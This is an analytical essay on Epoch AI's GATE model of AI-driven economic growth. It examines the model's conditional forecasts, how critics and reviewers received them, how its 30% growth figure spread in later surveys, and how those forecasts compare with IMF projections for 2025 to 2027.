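Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, which describe what would happen if the model's equations and settings were right. They are not the institute's own predictions. A conditional forecast can be correct even if nobody expects the future it describes. For example, an engineer can calculate how deeply a town would flood if the dam above it broke, without expecting it to break.

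Epoch AI considers the model most useful for finding broad patterns, such as investment in AI rising long before AI earns much, and calls the exact numbers substantially more uncertain and unreliable. In its launch post, Epoch AI also advised against precise readings, but it made a vague prediction about the real economy by describing the patterns as ones the world is likely to see.

Epoch AI made bolder claims when it announced GATE on social media, writing that the model "predicts trillion-dollar infrastructure investments, 30% annual growth, and full automation in decades". Cunningham (2025) later quoted this line in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Epoch AI invited people to change the parameters and see how hard it was to avoid such outcomes, and suggested that a central bank that took AI seriously would build something like GATE. In the same announcement, it listed several limitations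 and called the model a first approximation.

Economists often say that a model "predicts" whatever follows from its assumptions, even if they doubt the assumptions, but most people on social media would have taken this to mean that Epoch AI expected 30% growth. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Fradkin pointed out that many people at the institute thought a takeoff would take about 30 years, not two. Benzell replied that Besiroglu wasn't one of them.

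Three months after the launch, Potlogea and Ho rejected the default growth figure for 2027. They still concluded from the simulations that economists overrate the Baumol effect and that the world might be investing far too little in AI, and they described both conclusions as qualitative lessons. They also wrote that they were increasingly puzzled by highly confident skeptics, whose views they considered dominant among economists.

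### When rough numbers can support a conclusion

We can still learn from a model with wrong numbers if its errors don't affect the conclusion we draw. Someone who ignores air resistance will slightly misjudge when a dropped stone lands, but will be right that it keeps speeding up as it falls. For a feather, that conclusion would be wrong too, because a feather stops speeding up almost immediately.

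The safest conclusion to draw from GATE is that growth could become extremely fast if AI could do nearly every task and people could keep building more of it. This conclusion depends on GATE's assumption that AI can do nearly everything, but not on a planner that spends $25 trillion in 2025. Slow adoption or a shortage of robots would delay this growth but wouldn't prevent it if both problems were eventually solvable.

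Potlogea and Ho's claim that economists overrate the Baumol effect is less secure. It rests on simulations in which growth is already very fast when AI can do 30% or 40% of tasks. Such growth requires rapid automation, which in those simulations comes partly from enormous spending on chips, even when the planner has doubts. A fairer test would keep spending near its real level and measure the growth from partial automation.

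Their conclusion about investment is even weaker, because an error in GATE probably explains most of the gap between the planner's spending and actual spending.

Much of the debate is about the size of AI's effect on output, and calling these lessons qualitative obscures that too. Acemoglu agrees that AI will raise output, but he expects a far smaller gain. A model can help settle that disagreement only if its estimates are accurate enough to show whether growth will be 4% or 20%.

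### What reviewers thought it was good for

In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub wrote that GATE belonged on the reading list of any economist interested in the practical macroeconomics of AI. He expected its treatment of technological progress to become a benchmark. He thought that many of its assumptions about costs were controversial, but that writing them as equations gave people something definite to argue about.

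Golub complained mainly, about the writing, that the paper had no single, clear lesson. He couldn't have explained its central idea to a colleague on the walk from their offices to the parking lot. He recommended the approach of the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who often begins a paper with a simple model that makes one point. For GATE, the point might be that AI lets an economy accumulate labor. Golub disliked that phrase, though, because the economy really accumulates algorithms and chips. A digital worker is only a running copy of a program, which its owner can switch off at any time.

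A simple calculation with a few numbers from GATE illustrates this lesson. At the model's population growth of 0.25% a year, the human workforce takes about 280 years to double. If one H100 chip could do one person's work, chips for a second workforce of 3.6 billion would cost $108 trillion at $30,000 each, about a year of world output. Replacing the 30% that wear out each year would cost another $32 trillion a year, but doubling effective labor would add $63 trillion to yearly output.

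But if each digital worker needed ten chips, replacements would cost $324 trillion a year, far more than the economy could produce. The lesson therefore depends on digital workers becoming cheap. Potlogea and Ho attribute it to research on explosive growth that predates GATE, and say it is the one lesson they would take from that research.

Golub expected policy debates to be one of the model's main uses, so he wanted Epoch AI to add taxes and subsidies. For instance, a government might subsidize tools that make people more productive instead of AI that replaces them. He thought such policies would be fairly easy to add and could greatly change when automation happens.

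Before reading the paper, Benzell thought there was a 90% chance that a model like GATE would be useful for planning around different scenarios. By the end of the *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* episode, he was less impressed, calling its short-run predictions absurd and its growth rates after full automation meaningless. Fradkin saw GATE mainly as a way for technologists and economists to understand each other's assumptions, and Benzell agreed. He said that if combining the two groups' numbers gives a silly answer, either some of the numbers are silly or people should prepare for an explosion in growth.

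Benzell concluded that GATE made an intellectual contribution but was "not quite a practical tool yet". A finance ministry, for example, can't use it to compare tax policies or estimate how many people might lose their jobs. He wanted someone to build a version with government policies and more varied households, and said his own research on this had no funding.

### How the 30% figure spread

Cunningham's survey of growth forecasts, a draft dated November 2025, lists each source's forecast of the extra growth per year from AI. GATE's is the highest of 14 entries, at +30%. Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper is next at +18%, and none of the others exceeds 3%. Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest, at +0.07%.

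These figures measure different things. Acemoglu's is an average effect on US productivity over ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18% is the total growth rate in a scenario where AI reaches full automation within 20 years. GATE's 30% is also total growth, and applies to the whole world. If the column showed extra growth, GATE's entry would be about 27%, since the economy already grows by 3%.

Below the table, Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying he doesn't personally predict average US growth of 30% a year over the next ten years. Growth at that rate would make the economy almost 14 times as large. Erdil said the model does give that result with some reasonable settings, but that he expects such growth to take longer and that the model itself may be wrong. Someone who read only the table would miss these doubts.

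OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* features an article that cites Cunningham's collection as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict growth above 10%. The article also quotes several such predictions, including one of 10% to 15% a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But in Cunningham's extended draft, only GATE and a paper by Korinek and Suh have double-digit figures. Both figures are model results that depend on particular assumptions, and Erdil had said that he didn't expect GATE's figure to come true so soon.

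### GATE in later research

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Anthropic Institute, uses GATE more carefully. It presents three scenarios for the period up to 2030 and gives none of them a probability. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper lists GATE as one of several works to compare with this scenario, along with Davidson's takeoff model.

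Korinek and Jones had both given Epoch AI feedback on GATE, but their own model differs from it in most respects:

| | GATE | *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| What determines AI's abilities | Spending on chips and research | The user's choice of scenario |
| Physical work | AI can do it with enough compute | AI doesn't affect it directly |
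| Slow adoption | Left out | The user sets how widely people use AI |
| Capital | Separates chips from other capital | Treats all capital alike |
| Displaced workers | Switch instantly or never | Search for new jobs, and may be unemployed |
| Growth in the fastest main case | 23% in 2027 | 15% by 2030 |

The two elasticities are close, so they explain little of the difference in results. In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. At GATE's default growth rate for 2027, output would be 19% above a path of 3% annual growth after one year and 43% above it after two. GATE's default run therefore grows much faster than a scenario that leading economists called extreme.

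Korinek and colleagues also let users choose AI's future abilities directly, which is similar to Fradkin's suggestion to skip GATE's engineering detail. This makes their model easier to use with someone else's forecast of AI progress, but the model can't show how economic growth pays for better AI, which is the main feedback in GATE.

Two papers on more advanced AI, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), also cite GATE. These citations show that researchers still treat the model as part of the literature, but they are much weaker evidence of influence than a paper that builds on its equations.

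### The promised follow-up

At launch, Epoch AI called its findings preliminary and promised a more detailed technical paper "in the near future". It also planned to ask researchers and users over the following months which limitations to fix first. Neither that paper nor a second version of the model seems to have appeared. Epoch AI last revised the original paper on 12 March 2025, nine days before the launch post. In November 2026, its documentation still listed a sensitivity analysis and a better treatment of productivity as future work. Potlogea and Ho's essay is the closest thing to the promised follow-up.

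In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) wrote that GATE was already helping economists and researchers understand AI automation. The report includes ten testimonials from people who use the institute's work. Several praise specific products, such as its index of AI capabilities and its database of computing clusters, but none mentions GATE. Epoch AI picked these testimonials, so they aren't a fair sample of its readers, but they suggest that others have found its data more useful than GATE.

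The impact report also says that, in the model, more than a fifth of world output goes into AI even when investors are unsure how much AI can automate. In Potlogea and Ho's run with such uncertainty, the initial share was about 15%. The claim might still be true for a later year or if investors were less uncertain.

The report proposes, as further work, adjusting the equations and parameters until the model produces realistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho had raised a similar worry when they asked whether adding bottlenecks would force the model to give a desired answer. Whether that worry applies depends on what the developers adjust the model to match. Fitting adjustment costs to the prices companies paid for chips in 2025 would be ordinary calibration, but adding frictions until growth in 2027 looked believable would only build the developers' expectations into the model.

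Epoch AI's plans for 2026 don't mention GATE but include a different interactive model, which would extend current trends in AI companies' revenue and computing power a few years ahead. Such a model could be more useful for short-term forecasts, since it would start from what companies actually do.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett left Epoch AI in April 2025 to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu had led the work on GATE, so their departure probably made a second version less likely. But Epoch AI was also putting more of its effort into data and benchmarks, and it is unclear which change mattered more. Founding Mechanize gave three of GATE's developers a financial interest in automation, which is a reason to check their assumptions carefully. The main critics, however, criticized the equations without questioning anyone's motives.

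### Growth so far, and forecasts for 2027

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in October, estimates that the world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. It forecasts growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. With world output now at about $117 trillion, growth of 3.4% would add $4 trillion in 2027, compared with $27 trillion at GATE's 23%.

The comparison for 2025 is weak evidence about AI. GATE's economy hardly grows until AI takes over new tasks, because the model holds all other technology constant. If the planner stopped all ordinary investment to pay for chips, output would fall by about 2%. The real economy therefore probably grew faster than GATE's in 2025, whatever AI contributed.

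The slowdown in 2026 doesn't show that AI has had no effect either. According to Hou (2026), writing for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, the IMF expects conflict in the Middle East and higher energy prices to hold back growth, while investment in AI supports it. The IMF regards AI mainly as a source of demand for chips, data centers and other equipment, and says it isn't yet clear whether higher productivity will follow. According to *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock* (Nordqvist, 2026), the concentration of AI investment is also one reason the IMF thinks countries are less able to cope with further shocks.

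Surveys of longer-term expectations also give much lower growth forecasts than GATE. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper, surveyed five groups about US growth by 2030: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2% in typical official and private forecasts.

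Since GATE's results are conditional, the survey's conditional forecasts make a better comparison. The researchers also asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Experts expected US growth of only around 4% in that scenario, to which economists gave a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. So the experts disagree with GATE largely about how much growth very capable AI would bring, not just about how soon it will arrive.

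### What a wrong forecast would show

If world output grows by about 3% in 2027, the default run will have been wrong by about 20 percentage points. This shouldn't change many minds about the 2030s, because people on both sides of that debate (Potlogea, Ho, Benzell and Fradkin) all thought the default figure was very unlikely.

The miss also wouldn't disprove GATE's account of what happens after a $25 trillion investment, because nobody made that investment. But it would confirm that the default run is a poor guide to what real companies and governments will do.

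This defense won't work forever, because the largest training runs keep growing even without a planner and should eventually be large enough for AI to take over new tasks in GATE. We can estimate when by starting with GATE's largest training run at the beginning of 2025 and letting it grow steadily. The first row below assumes growth of five orders of magnitude in a decade, the trend Epoch AI assumed when it set the FLOP gap. The other rows add improvements in algorithms. The last two columns give the maximum rise in output in the first year of new automation, before ordinary capital expands, with the default ρ and unlimited inference compute.

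| Yearly growth of the largest training run, in eFLOP | New automation begins | Largest rise in output, if workers move | Largest rise in output, if workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | Late 2029 | 16% | 9% |
| 5.4-fold (algorithms improve by 70% a year) | Early 2028 | 24% | 14% |
| 9.5-fold (algorithms become three times as efficient each year) | Mid-2027 | 34% | 20% |

Judging by the default run, these figures are about 50% too high because inference compute is limited. But even if we reduce the table's figures accordingly, the lowest is about 6%, twice the recent growth rate.

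By about 2031, low investment will therefore no longer explain slow growth. If training runs have passed GATE's threshold by then and the world economy is still growing by 3% a year, something else in the model must be wrong. AI might need far more compute than GATE assumes, it might be unable to do physical work without robots, or companies might be slow to adopt it. Growth figures alone couldn't show which of these was the cause. A defender could always raise the compute requirement and so delay the threshold, but a model that needed this change every few years would be of little use for forecasting.

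Fast growth wouldn't prove GATE right. Benzell joked that the easiest way to get 23% growth in 2027 would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026, because rebuilding after a war raises output quickly. Someone would have to check that the growth came from AI doing more of the world's work.

Official statistics could also miss some of AI's benefits. Benzell thought digital services might improve enormously without much effect on measured output, and GATE doesn't model improvements in quality. If people get good legal advice from a free AI system instead of paying a lawyer, measured output could fall even though they are better off.
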